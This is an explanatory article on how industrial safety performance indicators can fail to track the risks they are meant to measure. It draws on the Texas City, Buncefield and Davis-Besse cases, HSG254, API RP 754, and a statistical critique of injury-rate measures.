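# Safety performance indicators: checking that they track the risks they are meant to measure

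## What safety indicators are for, and how they misled managers at Texas City

A safety performance indicator is a number that an organisation records regularly to show how well it is controlling a danger. Common examples are injury rates, leak counts and the share of safety tests that staff complete on time. Managers use indicators to decide where money and attention should go, company boards use them to judge managers, and regulators use them to choose which sites to inspect. These uses all depend on the number moving with the danger, but sometimes the number improves for years while the danger grows. Much of the later writing on the subject starts from the explosion at the BP refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180.

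The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traced the accident to a 170-foot distillation tower that operators were restarting after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while none came out. The level gauge covered only a short span within the bottom nine feet, and at 1:04 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the tower held 158. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, the pressure opened three relief valves, and the liquid ran into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a stack open to the air and no flare to burn off what came through. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

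### What the managers were watching

Texas City looked safe by the measure its managers watched most, the recordable injury rate. This is the number of work injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, or about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The refinery's rate was a third of the industry average, and in July 2004 the site reported a "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. On 15 March 2005, the site's own safety planners wrote that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, and six days before the explosion, the refinery's top manager told supervisors that safety performance in the new year "may be the best ever".

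The safety planners had plenty of evidence that the refinery was becoming less safe. Losses of containment, or escapes of material from pipes and vessels, rose 52 percent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Staff closed 95 percent of the refinery's process safety action items in 2002 and 79 percent in 2004, against a target of 90. In 2004 a furnace pipe ruptured and caused a $30 million fire, and three workers died in two other accidents. The rise in losses of containment is much more likely to reflect real deterioration than increased reporting, although a rising count alone could mean either. The planners believed that fear of the consequences was keeping some incidents out of the records, and equipment was also spending more time out of service.

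An injury rate could be so good in a year with three deaths because deaths counted for little or nothing in it. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, points out that the official American rate leaves deaths out. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's own version included them but gave a death the same weight as any other recordable injury. The refinery had about 1,800 employees, so on their hours alone one more case of any kind would raise the rate by roughly 0.06, and a small drop in cuts and sprains would cancel out a death.

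BP also tied pay to the recordable injury rate, which in 2003–2004 was the only safety measure in the bonus plan that covered most of the workforce. That plan based 50 percent of the payout on "cost leadership" and 10 percent on safety. Senior managers had individual contracts in which health, safety and environment together typically made up less than 20 percent of the weighting. The safety items were deaths, days away from work, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents. The refinery's process safety staff also tracked equipment inspections and relief valve testing, among other things, but none of those figures were used in the contracts or the bonuses.

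Hopkins thinks the ten percent mattered despite being small, because a bonus is praise as well as money, and the site did drive its reported injury rate very low. How far such rewards reduce injuries, and how far they reduce reports of injuries, is a separate question. BP paid the Texas City workforce extra for 2004, the year of the three deaths, because the injury rate had improved.

The most direct evidence that the injury rate changed a decision comes from BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining, who stated that executives had considered stepping in further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. This account deserves some caution, because a misleading number is a more comfortable explanation than a refused budget. BP's refining leadership had asked the site for a 25 percent budget reduction for 2005, and the refinery's manager got less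 than half of that money restored. Two refining vice presidents had also heard, in February 2005, the main findings of a survey of 1,080 employees, which reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". BP's executives therefore had other evidence, and the injury rate seems to have mattered because they could set it against that evidence and feel entitled to wait.

### Personal safety and process safety

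Five months after the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to have outsiders examine its safety management. BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, the former secretary of state James Baker. The panel was asked to examine all five of BP's American refineries, but not to find the causes of the explosion. It concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance" (quoted in the trade press by the journalist Uchenna Izundu). The Chemical Safety Board's investigators reached the same view from the accident itself, and counted inadequate methods of measuring safety among its underlying causes.

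Process safety is the control of fires, explosions and releases from industrial processing. Personal safety concerns falls, cuts, crushed hands, electrocutions and vehicle accidents. The two require different precautions, since handrails, gloves and seat belts don't protect against a faulty level gauge. Everyday hazards cause most injuries and deaths at work, so an injury rate mostly reflects how well a company manages those hazards, and a refinery can manage them very well while its pipes corrode. Hopkins had earlier found the same pattern at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, which had an impeccable record on lost-time injuries before it exploded. He remarks that nobody in aviation would use staff injuries to judge whether an airline's planes are likely to crash. He follows the safety researcher Andrew Hale in blaming the confusion partly on the injury pyramid, an old diagram that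 people misread as showing that minor accidents lead to major ones.

This problem was known before 2005. After investigating incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, Britain's Health and Safety Executive had told the company that it needed separate indicators for process safety. In the United States, an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people in 1989. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) afterward observed that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing on the traditional measures, and said it would consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing sites to inspect. Yet the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that federal OSHA carried out no planned comprehensive process safety inspections at any oil refinery between 1995 and March 2005. OSHA continued to concentrate on workplaces with high injury rates,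 and Texas City ranked near the bottom on that measure.

### Why managers need substitutes

Managers track leak counts and test records because disasters are usually too rare to measure safety by. For a whole country, deaths are sometimes frequent enough to use. Hopkins gives the example of Chinese coal mines, which he says were killing well over 10,000 miners a year. He says that if the mines doubled their safety audits and the deaths continued at the same rate, no one would say that safety had improved. But a single refinery can go years without a catastrophe, so a year without one doesn't show whether the plant is sound or close to failure. The Baker panel warned that a quiet stretch may even make things worse by breeding complacency. Managers therefore have to count something that happens more often and is close enough to the disaster to carry information about it. Hopkins advises moving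 back along the chain of events only as far as necessary to find occurrences that one can count.

The concepts of a barrier and a precursor event help in finding safety indicators. A barrier is a piece of equipment, a procedure or a human action that stops an accident sequence or limits its harm. The high-level alarm on the Texas City tower was a barrier that failed. A precursor event is one that could have led to a serious accident but did not. Between 1994 and 2004, the blowdown system in the same unit had eight serious incidents, and in six of them flammable vapour formed a cloud at or near ground level that a spark could have ignited. BP and Amoco, the previous owner, investigated at most three of the eight.

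Eight incidents in ten years are too few to make a useful rate, but BP could have counted a more frequent precursor. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in this tower rose above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Of everything BP might have counted, these events were the closest to the accident that happened. The control system had stored the readings, and BP had a computer program for recording when units went outside their operating limits. But nobody had set an upper limit for the level in this tower or switched on the feature that would have reported such events to operations managers.

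An indicator's validity is the degree to which it reflects the risk that managers use it to represent, so the same number can be valid for one use and not for another. The Texas City injury rate may have been a fair guide to the risk of falls and cuts, but it was a very poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of an unchanged situation gives the same result. In 2004 auditors found that 25 percent of operators in the unit that later exploded received annual performance appraisals, in which supervisors check what operators know. According to the records of the person who ran the appraisals, the figure was 100 percent. When two measurements of the same thing differ that much, managers cannot safely act on either until someone has found out why.

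### The wrong hazard, or the wrong end of time?

Many people concluded from Texas City that a company that wants early warning of trouble should watch leading indicators. Loosely, these measure precautions, such as the share of the refinery's relief valves tested by the due date, while lagging indicators measure failures, such as its losses of containment. On the usual account, BP went wrong by relying on lagging indicators, which register trouble only after it has happened. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board repeated the familiar comparison of this reliance to driving by the rear-view mirror. The Baker panel, in a passage that Hopkins quotes, blamed BP's "reliance on lagging, after-the-fact indicators" for its failure to notice that conditions were getting worse.

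Hopkins thinks this conflates two distinctions. The injury rate was a lagging indicator, but it failed because it measured personal safety. The panel's recommendations support his view. The most important new indicator it proposed for BP was also a lagging one, a combined count of fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries.

Hopkins keeps the distinctions apart with a grid that has the hazard on one side and leading or lagging on the other. He leaves the cells empty, but figures from the Chemical Safety Board's investigation can fill them.

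| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | Observations of people at work under the behavioural safety programme: 48,000 in 2004 | Recordable injury rate: a third of the industry average |
| Process safety | Process safety action items closed: 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004 | Losses of containment: 399 in 2002, 607 in 2004 |

Both personal safety measures looked good while both process safety measures were getting worse. Replacing the lagging injury rate with the leading count of observations would have left BP's managers just as reassured. They would have had two years of warning before the explosion if they had paid attention to the leaks, which were also a lagging indicator.

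The usual lesson still holds where the first failure of a barrier may also be the catastrophe. Managers there cannot wait for failures to accumulate, so they have to look at inspections and tests instead. Hopkins accepts this, but his reason is that such failures are rare. If enough failures occur in the relevant period to make a rate, he considers a count of them a good indicator, even though each failure lies in the past. He also warns against ignoring a warning sign merely because it is too unusual to count. At Longford, an odd episode of very low temperatures preceded the explosion and called for a response, even though it would have been useless as an indicator.

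Another reason not to rely on the terms "leading" and "lagging" is that people use them inconsistently. In a 2006 guide from the British regulator, an alarm that fails when staff test it is a leading indicator under the formal definition but a lagging one in one of the examples. Hopkins prefers to ask whether a number measures safety activity, failures in tests or failures in use. The Chemical Safety Board kept both terms when it asked the American Petroleum Institute and the steelworkers' union to draw up common process safety indicators. That request led to the industry standard API RP 754.

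### Four questions to ask of any indicator

The first thing to check about a safety indicator is whether it addresses the hazard at all, and the injury rate at Texas City did not. One way to check is to imagine the accident developing and ask when the number would change. An overfilling tower does not change an injury count until someone is hurt. Other indicators address the hazard only partly. BP's refining business reported oil spills to the company's leadership, but it counted spills of more than one barrel and classed them as environmental performance. A threshold that makes sense for pollution may have little to do with the risk of an explosion.

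An indicator can concern the right hazard and still fail to register a change in it. The tower's level gauge, though an instrument rather than a performance indicator, had this problem. It measured the liquid level only over a range that ended below nine feet, and its reading drifted downwards while the liquid climbed towards the top of the tower. Counts have a similar limit when events are rare. A site that has one explosion in twenty years cannot tell from its explosion count whether this year was more dangerous than last. A count of several hundred losses of containment a year can show such a change, and a jump from 399 to 607 is hard to attribute to chance.

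It is harder to establish whether an indicator predicts serious events, and Texas City alone is not enough evidence. The refinery's leak count rose before the explosion, as one would expect if leaks are a warning, but investigators studied this refinery because it exploded. Other refineries may have had just as many leaks and no disaster, and we cannot tell from this case how many did. Showing that leaks predict explosions would require data from many sites, including those where nothing happened. The 607 losses of containment in 2004 were also a mixture of incidents, and the total gave no indication that a tower in one particular unit would be overfilled.

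An indicator may also stop measuring what it measured when people chose it. In 2003 BP removed the closure rate for process safety action items from its bonus formula, and the refinery's process safety manager said that the rate had been falling ever since. Perhaps staff stopped doing work that no longer earned a bonus, in which case the drop from 95 to 79 percent was a real loss of safety. But Hopkins points out that people under pressure to close such items can close them badly without being dishonest, and the consultants who surveyed Texas City thought the site was at high risk of developing a habit of ticking boxes and then forgetting about the danger. Some of the 95 percent may therefore have been items closed without the work being done properly. To find out, someone would have had to inspect the equipment for a sample of the items closed each year.

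## Deriving indicators from the accidents to be prevented

An organisation can choose safety indicators that seem relevant from the numbers it already collects, or it can start with the accidents it wants to prevent and work out what to count to get warning of them. American employers keep injury records anyway, which helps explain why BP's managers at Texas City had an injury rate but no count of overfilled towers.

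Starting with the accidents takes more work, but it shows gaps in what the site measures. Staff list the ways a serious accident could happen at their site and the barriers meant to prevent each one. They write down what each barrier must achieve and choose an indicator for it. Finally, they check the list for barriers that have no indicator.

*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), usually called HSG254, gives a detailed version of this procedure. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote it with the Chemical Industries Association. Companies don't have to follow the guide, but those that do will normally be doing enough to comply with British law.

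### The six steps of HSG254

In HSE's method, a company first appoints someone to promote the work and forms a team that includes employees who know at first hand how its systems deteriorate. It also brings in senior managers, who will have to act on the results.

In the second step the team decides what can go wrong and where. HSE's worked example is a business that stores liquid chemicals in two tank farms of 80 tanks each, with most of the chemicals arriving by ship. The team lists accidents such as a spill from a tank, a leak from the pipeline between the dock and the tanks, or a fire in a road tanker. It then lists the immediate causes, such as corrosion, damage and overfilling, and asks what could lead to each one. A tank could overfill because of poor communication, a failed instrument, a faulty gauge or a wrongly routed delivery.

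The third step is to list the risk control systems, HSE's term for parts of the management system such as inspection and maintenance, staff competence, or permits for dangerous work. They are broader than a single alarm or procedure, since one maintenance programme keeps many barriers working. For overfilling, HSE names four: staff competence, operating procedures, instruments and alarms, and communication. The team writes down what each system should achieve, specifically enough that everyone can agree on whether it has happened. Instruments and alarms, for example, should correctly indicate when conditions go beyond safe operating limits. A lagging indicator then records each time the system falls short.

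The team chooses leading indicators only in the fourth step. It looks for the parts of each system that staff must get right every time, that tend to deteriorate, or that staff carry out most often, and sets up routine checks on them. Each leading indicator has a tolerance, the point at which a shortfall is reported to senior management. HSE wants the management team, not the person responsible for the activity, to set the tolerance. The fifth step is to collect the data and present them on a single sheet, and the sixth is a periodic review.

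HSE calls the pairing of leading and lagging indicators on each risk control system "dual assurance". If the leading indicators look good but the lagging one looks bad, HSE suggests that the control system probably doesn't work even when staff carry it out as planned. If the leading indicators look bad but the lagging one looks good, HSE thinks the leading indicators are probably too far removed from whatever prevents the failure. For instance, a site might be measuring how many staff have finished their induction training when their competence at a particular process matters more.

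That last diagnosis is risky where failures are rare. A lagging count can stay at zero for years after the precautions have lapsed, because nothing has yet tested them. A company that followed HSE's advice too readily would discard its early warning because nothing had gone wrong. Before dropping a leading indicator, it should estimate how many failures it would have expected by then if the precautions had weakened.

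### What a short list leaves out

HSE wants companies to use few indicators, because busy managers lose interest in long lists and because data cost money to collect. In the worked example, each risk control system gets one lagging indicator and at most two leading ones, so the team has to discard most of its candidate indicators.

The chosen indicators barely cover earth bonding, the electrical connections that carry static charge away before it can cause a spark. HSE considered counting fires started by static, and measuring how much of the plant had its bonding in place and within specification. It selected neither, reasoning that the inspection and maintenance programme would cover bonding. But the lagging indicator for that programme counts leaks from hoses, pumps, valves, tanks and similar equipment, and a broken earth connection doesn't cause a leak. The leading indicator is the share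 of all safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when staff inspect or test it. A broken connection would lower this figure only if the site has put earth bonding on its list of safety-critical equipment, and then only slightly, because the list includes so much other equipment.

HSE recommends cross-checking against the accident scenarios when choosing what to monitor. If the team repeated this check after shortening its list of indicators, it would find that a fire started by static no longer has its own indicator.

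### Activity, test failures and failures in use

Sorting candidate indicators into leading and lagging helps less than HSE intended, because HSE used the terms in several ways. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins sorted the indicators in HSE's guide into three kinds. For alarms, an activity measure is the share of tests that staff complete on schedule, a test-failure measure is the share of alarms that fail those tests, and a failure-in-use measure is the number that fail when needed.

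Under HSE's formal definition, a failed test is a leading indicator. The definition does not cover measures of activity, though most of the guide's examples treat these as leading too. But HSE also describes leading indicators as inputs and lagging indicators as outcomes, which would make a failed test lagging. This seems to be why one of its lagging indicators is the number of instruments and alarms that fail "either in use or during testing".

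The three kinds of measure can give very different pictures of the same plant. Hopkins points out that one site can keep strictly to its testing schedule and find that many items don't work, while another falls behind with its tests although all its equipment is sound. He noticed that the Baker panel's examples of active monitoring, such as the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection, were all activity measures, and the panel did not mention the results of the inspections.

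HSE chooses better indicators for some systems than for others. For inspection and maintenance, it uses the share of equipment that performs to specification, because this is much closer to the desired outcome than the share of inspections completed on schedule, which it describes as a frequently used indicator. For instruments and alarms, however, it uses the share of tests completed on schedule and leaves out the share of alarms that go off at the right point. Failed tests do enter the lagging count, but they are mixed with failures in use, even though an alarm that fails a test only needs repair and one that fails during a delivery may lead to the loss of the tank. A site that tested its alarms twice as often would also find more faults, and so look worse on the combined count.

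Hopkins ranks failures in use above the other two kinds, because each one means that the plant has come closer to a major incident. He recommends counting them where there are enough to make a rate. Where there are not, he turns to tests, and to activity only if tests also provide too little to count. The choice depends on the scale being considered, which he calls a zoom effect. For instance, a company with fifty fuel terminals might be able to count the alarms that fail in use, while the manager of one terminal might have to rely on tests.

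A count of failures in use also depends on how often the barrier is needed. Engineers call each of these occasions a demand. If alarm failures drop from six to three, the alarms may have become more reliable, or there may have been half as many demands. The site can only tell which if it records demands too.

### The four tiers of API RP 754

Each site that follows HSG254 develops its own list of indicators, so an outsider can't easily use the results to compare companies. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the trade association for the American oil and gas industry, instead wrote common definitions that every refinery and petrochemical plant could use. It first published them in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. API (2026) announced the fourth and current edition on 6 August 2026.

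API sorts process safety indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 covers losses of containment with the most serious consequences, such as a serious injury, an evacuation of the neighbourhood, a costly fire, or the escape of more than a set quantity of a dangerous material. Tier 2 covers losses of containment with lesser consequences. Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems, such as when a process goes outside its safe limits or a relief valve has to open. The startups at Texas City in which the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its gauge would have counted as Tier 3 events if BP had set a limit for the level. Tier 4 covers the management system itself, including whether inspections and training are up to date.

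API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for public reporting by companies and the industry. It intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use, because those indicators are unique to each facility.

A common definition prevents a company from quietly switching to a more lenient one after a bad year, but the definition changes from time to time. API revised the Tier 1 and Tier 2 thresholds in the second edition, in 2016, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's guide to these metrics. The fourth edition updates the cost thresholds for inflation and refines how companies assess fires, explosions and releases that don't ignite. Some adjustment for inflation is necessary because, with a fixed dollar threshold, smaller and smaller fires would count each year. Anyone who compares counts made under two editions has to reclassify one set of events first.

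Tier 1 and Tier 2 counts also have limits at a single site. There may be too few events in a year to show any change, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board has also objected. The count also doesn't identify which barrier is weakening, because a corroded pipe and an overfilled tank each add one to the total. A company's board can use Tiers 1 and 2 to compare the company with others, but the person who runs the tank farm needs measures for the tank farm's own barriers. API largely lets the site choose these measures, and HSG254 provides one method for choosing them.

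### The overfilled tank at Buncefield

The 2005 fire at Buncefield shows how much depends on choosing indicators well. The official account of its causes is *Buncefield*, by the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, which together regulate major hazards in England and Wales as the Competent Authority.

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began to deliver petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. A gauge in the tank sent the level to a screen in the control room, where three alarms were meant to sound at successively higher readings. At 3:05 the next morning, the reading stopped rising while the tank continued to fill. A separate high-level switch, set above all three alarm levels, should then have closed the valves and sounded its own alarm, but it did not respond either. At 5:37, petrol began to spill from the vents in the tank's roof.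 More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, shortly after six. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, perhaps because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

The three alarms and the switch provided only two barriers against this accident, because all three alarms took their reading from the same gauge. A team listing the barriers might have counted four. The screen also displayed an emergency stop button that was supposed to close the valves at the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it, and a number of the supervisors didn't know that. A team listing barriers therefore has to check what the equipment does and ask which items would fail together.

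The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank came back from maintenance on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never properly identified the cause. The site had an electronic defects log, but staff did not use it consistently, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge had failed. Hopkins ranks failures in use as the best kind of measure, and the gauge stuck often enough for the site to calculate a rate. A tally on a sheet of paper would have been enough to track it. The Competent Authority found that the site had no adequate framework for setting process safety indicators, and believes that a few fairly simple ones would have alerted management, a convincing claim in the case of the gauge.

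It is less clear that an ordinary indicator would have exposed the problem with the switch. The switch had a test lever and was ready to act when the lever was horizontal. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit, as a rising tank lid would have done, and lowering it disabled the switch. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had included the lower position only so that customers could also use the model to detect low levels, and it served no purpose on Tank 912. A padlock should have held the lever horizontal, but TAV had not explained the padlock's importance. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought it was meant to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it. After the periodic tests, they left the lever unsecured, either already in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

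So the test itself could disable the switch. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) adds that maintenance tests had found the switch to be working, while the operating staff said it was not. A measure based on test failures would have recorded the switch as working. To find the fault, someone who understood the lever would have had to look at it after the testers had left.

Other signs of trouble with the switches were easy to count. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, yet the tank stayed in use and the switch was not replaced until 1 July. Tank 911, a very busy petrol tank, ran without a working switch for at least nine months. Some of the companies that Hopkins studied count the safety devices that staff have bypassed, and the number of days on which a tank operates without a working switch would be a similar measure.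 Total, the oil company whose employees ran the site, did evaluate its contractors' performance, but the evaluation concerned personal safety, as the injury rate at Texas City did. It covered personal protection on site and did not assess technical ability.

### Forty switches, all tested on time

An activity measure can overstate the protection that safety switches provide. In an invented example, a company has 40 tanks, each with a high-level switch that staff test once a year. This year they carry out all 40 tests on time, and 3 switches fail. The activity measure, which is the share of tests done on time, is 100 percent despite the failures.

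To find out how well the switches protected the tanks, one has to estimate how long the three had been out of order. If failures arise evenly between tests, a switch that fails its annual test has been useless for half a year on average. The average unavailability, or the share of the time for which a switch would not have acted, is therefore:

(3 ÷ 40) × ½ = 0.0375, or 3.75 percent

Now suppose that the level in one tank or another reaches its switch 80 times a year. The expected number of times that the switch will not respond is:

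80 × 0.0375 = 3

On those three occasions the tank will overflow unless someone notices in time, yet the company can truthfully report perfect compliance with its testing schedule for the same year.

If staff tested the switches every six months and failures arose at the same rate, they would still find about 3 failures a year, but in 80 tests. Each failed switch would have been out of order for three months on average, so the unavailability would fall to 1.875 percent and the unprotected demands to 1.5. The number of failed tests would stay the same even though the danger from failed switches had halved. The company should therefore track the share of tests that fail, together with the interval between tests. It still needs the activity measure, because skipping the most troublesome switches would make the share of failures look too low.

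The calculation assumes that a failed switch stays failed until its next test, that demands are no more likely when a switch is broken, and that the test leaves the switch in working order. Buncefield showed that the last assumption can be wrong. Suppose that staff in the invented fleet leave four more switches disabled after testing them. Those four don't work all year, which adds 10 percentage points to the unavailability and 8 unprotected demands, bringing the total to about 11 demands. At the next test, someone raises the lever, the alarm circuit is triggered and the four switches pass. The company still reports that it has tested every switch and that 3 out of 40 have failed.

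The 80 demands also matter, because each one means that the people and instruments that should have stopped the delivery earlier did not. At Buncefield the eight supervisors each used the gauge's alarms differently, and when storage space was short they occasionally let a tank fill past the highest of the three alarm levels. Halving the number of demands would prevent as many unprotected demands as halving the unavailability of the switches.

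### Looking for the empty cell

Once a team has chosen its measures, it can list them beside the barriers they are meant to track. This table does so for the overfilling of a tank in the invented fleet. The last barrier is the bund, a wall around the tank that holds back spilled liquid.

| Barrier | What it must achieve | Measure that would show it weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Check before a delivery | The tank has room for the whole delivery | Deliveries that staff had to divert for lack of room (failure in use) |
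| Level gauge and its alarms | Staff know the true level in time to act | Times a gauge stuck (failure in use) |
| High-level switch | The flow stops before the tank overflows | Share of switches that fail their test: 3 of 40 (test failure) |
| Return of the switch to service after a test | The switch can act until the next test | |
| Bund | Spilled fuel stays around the tank | Share of bund joints that leak on inspection (test failure) |

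With that cell empty, the four disabled switches would go unnoticed. A team could fill the cell by having someone other than the testers visit a random sample of switches between tests and record how many levers are horizontal and locked. Removing the need for the measure may be better. After the fire, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal, which leaves much less to check.

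The table has a row for the bund because the accident path at Buncefield continued after the fuel spilled. Fuel and firefighting water leaked through joints and pipe openings in the bund walls and reached the groundwater. According to the Competent Authority, staff had seen joints leaking before the fire, but nobody had repaired the leaks they noted in one of the bunds or investigated the root cause.

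Some organisations may want to summarise such tables as a single coverage figure, the share of identified accident paths on which at least one indicator would show that a barrier is weakening. This figure helps to identify accidents that no indicator tracks, such as the static fire in HSE's example. However, it counts the overfill path here as covered even though one of its five rows has no entry. A site could report 100 percent coverage with its switches disabled, so managers also need to see the table. Where a site has a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use), staff can also link each row to the claim it supports.

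A table like this can only include accidents and barriers that someone has thought of. At Buncefield, the company's manual required a list of safety-critical parts, but the people who drew it up had little guidance, and the list was inaccurate. Indicators based on that list would have had the same omissions.

### The reactor head at Davis-Besse

Some barriers have no small failures during use that can be counted. For example, the steel head of a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel helps to hold in the cooling water, and if it gives way the plant has a loss-of-coolant accident. Under Hopkins's rule, the indicators then come from earlier in the sequence, from inspections of the head and signs of leakage around it.

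In March 2002 the operators of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leakage from cracked tubes had extensively corroded the head of the reactor vessel. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, describes this as the most serious safety issue to face the U.S. commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The head had not failed. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, a brochure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the plant's emergency systems would have activated if it had.

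The corrosion had gone on for years. An NRC inspection team found several "missed opportunities", when maintenance and corrective work had failed to detect and deal with signs of it inside the containment, the building that encloses the reactor. The NRC had meanwhile allowed the plant to delay the shutdown during which staff were to inspect the vessel for cracked tubes.

GAO's auditors wrote in their draft that oversight of the plant "did not generate accurate, complete information on plant conditions". The NRC (2004) agreed with part of this in its reply but considered the draft unbalanced and rejected two of the recommendations. The criticism concerns oversight as a whole and does not establish what any particular indicator showed before the discovery.

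A count of radioactive releases would have stayed at zero while corrosion thinned the metal, because the head had not yet failed. A more promising indicator of the corrosion would have been the number of unexplained traces of leakage in the containment, along with how long each had gone unexplained.

A measure of overdue inspections might have failed for a different reason. When a regulator agrees to delay an inspection, the due date moves and the inspection no longer counts as overdue. The share of inspections done on time can then stay at 100 percent even as barriers go longer without being inspected. A plant can avoid this by recording the time since each barrier was last inspected, regardless of the current due date.

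## Working out whether the counts can show a change

A site that had two serious leaks last year and four this year may have become twice as dangerous, or the increase may be due to chance. Before a company relies on an indicator, it can calculate how large a change the count could show and how many years that would take. For rare events, the change would often have to be so large, or the wait so long, that the company does better to count something else.

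### The Poisson model of rare events

The standard tool for this is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events occur at random at a steady average rate. If a site expects λ events in a period, the probability of exactly N events is:

λ^N × e^(−λ) ÷ N!

Here e is about 2.718, and N! is N multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1 (0! is 1). A site that expects two leaks a year will have none in about 14 percent of years and four or more in another 14 percent. So about two years in seven will look either perfect or alarming, even if the danger never changes.

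*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) applies this model to the recordable injury rate (TRIR). It assumes that each hour of work brings either one injury or none, that the probability of injury is the same in every hour, and that one injury does not affect the probability of another. The paper accepts that some work is more dangerous, but argues that the differences even out over enough hours.

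The assumptions don't always hold. The Texas City explosion injured 180 people, so a company that counted injured people would be treating one event as 180 independent ones. It should count the explosion once. Risk can also vary from hour to hour. If startups are more dangerous than steady running, a refinery with more startups this year will probably have more leaks, even if its equipment is as sound as before.

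Both problems usually make counts vary more than the Poisson model predicts. Under the model, the variance of a series of counts (the average squared distance from their mean) should roughly equal the mean. If a site's monthly leak counts have a variance twice their mean, the site should multiply its margins of error by the square root of two, or about 1.4.

### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

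A confidence interval is a range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. If analysts calculate 95 percent intervals for many sites, about 95 in 100 of the intervals will contain the site's true rate. Hallowell and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which one can work out on a basic calculator. For x events in n trials, with p = x ÷ n and z = 1.96, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

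When each trial is an hour of work, n is huge and p is tiny, and the limits on the expected number of events are very nearly:

x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x + 0.96)

A company with one injury in 200,000 hours therefore has a rate of 1.00 and an interval from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its rate doubles, but the new interval, 0.55 to 7.29, overlaps most of the old one. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, two or more of the three injuries would fall in the second period half the time.

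Hallowell and colleagues describe the interval as the range of results that the company's safety system is "designed to produce", which confuses the underlying rate with future counts. The interval from 0.18 to 5.66 expresses uncertainty about the rate. If the rate were exactly 1.00, the company would have zero to three injuries in 98 percent of such periods.

A count of zero also has an upper limit. If each trial has a probability p of producing an event, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. The "rule of three" follows: after n trials without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the probability is about 3/n. (The Wilson formula gives 3.84/n because it allows for error in both directions.)

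If a company tests 40 tank switches and all of them pass, as many as 7.5 percent of such switches could still be faulty. If a plant has run for 20 years without an explosion, the company can conclude only that the explosion rate is probably below 0.15 a year, or about one every seven years. To show from experience alone that the rate is below one in 10,000 years, a company would need 30,000 plant-years with no explosion and no change in the danger.

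### Injury rates at ten construction companies

Hallowell and colleagues also analysed monthly figures for recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten companies in the Construction Safety Research Alliance, a research body that brings companies and academics together. For each company, they fitted several statistical models to the injury rate, chose the one that fitted best and checked it on data they had held back. They then used simulations to estimate how much of the result came from random variation.

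The researchers concluded that the injury rate is 96 to 98 percent random, and that at least 100 months of data are needed before past rates predict future ones reasonably well. A client who hires a contractor with a rate of 0.75 therefore can't expect the same rate on the next project. The finding was awkward for some of them, because they had used the injury rate in earlier studies to judge which safety practices work.

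The numbers behind this conclusion have a serious problem. The paper reports 3.26 trillion hours of work over 15 years. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that would take about 109 million full-time workers, or nearly 11 million at each of ten construction companies. Its opening summary also gives the period as 17 years. When Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) republished the study under the same title in a peer-reviewed journal, they dropped the 17-year figure but kept the 3.26 trillion hours.

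The figure of 3.26 trillion hours may be a mistake for 3.26 billion. With billions, the companies would average about 11,000 workers each, which is plausible. Billions would also fit better with the finding that the rate is almost entirely random. At a rate of 1.00, an average company would have about nine injuries a month, and chance alone would typically move that number by a third. With trillions, it would have about 9,000 a month, and chance would typically move the rate by only about 1 percent, which would make the finding very surprising.

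Hallowell and colleagues' figure of 96 to 98 percent comes from their best model, which predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 percent of trials. A model can miss for reasons other than chance, such as leaving out something that affects injuries, so the figure doesn't establish that chance caused 96 percent of the variation. The 100 months can't be a general rule, because precision depends mainly on the number of injuries, and a large company accumulates them faster than a small one.

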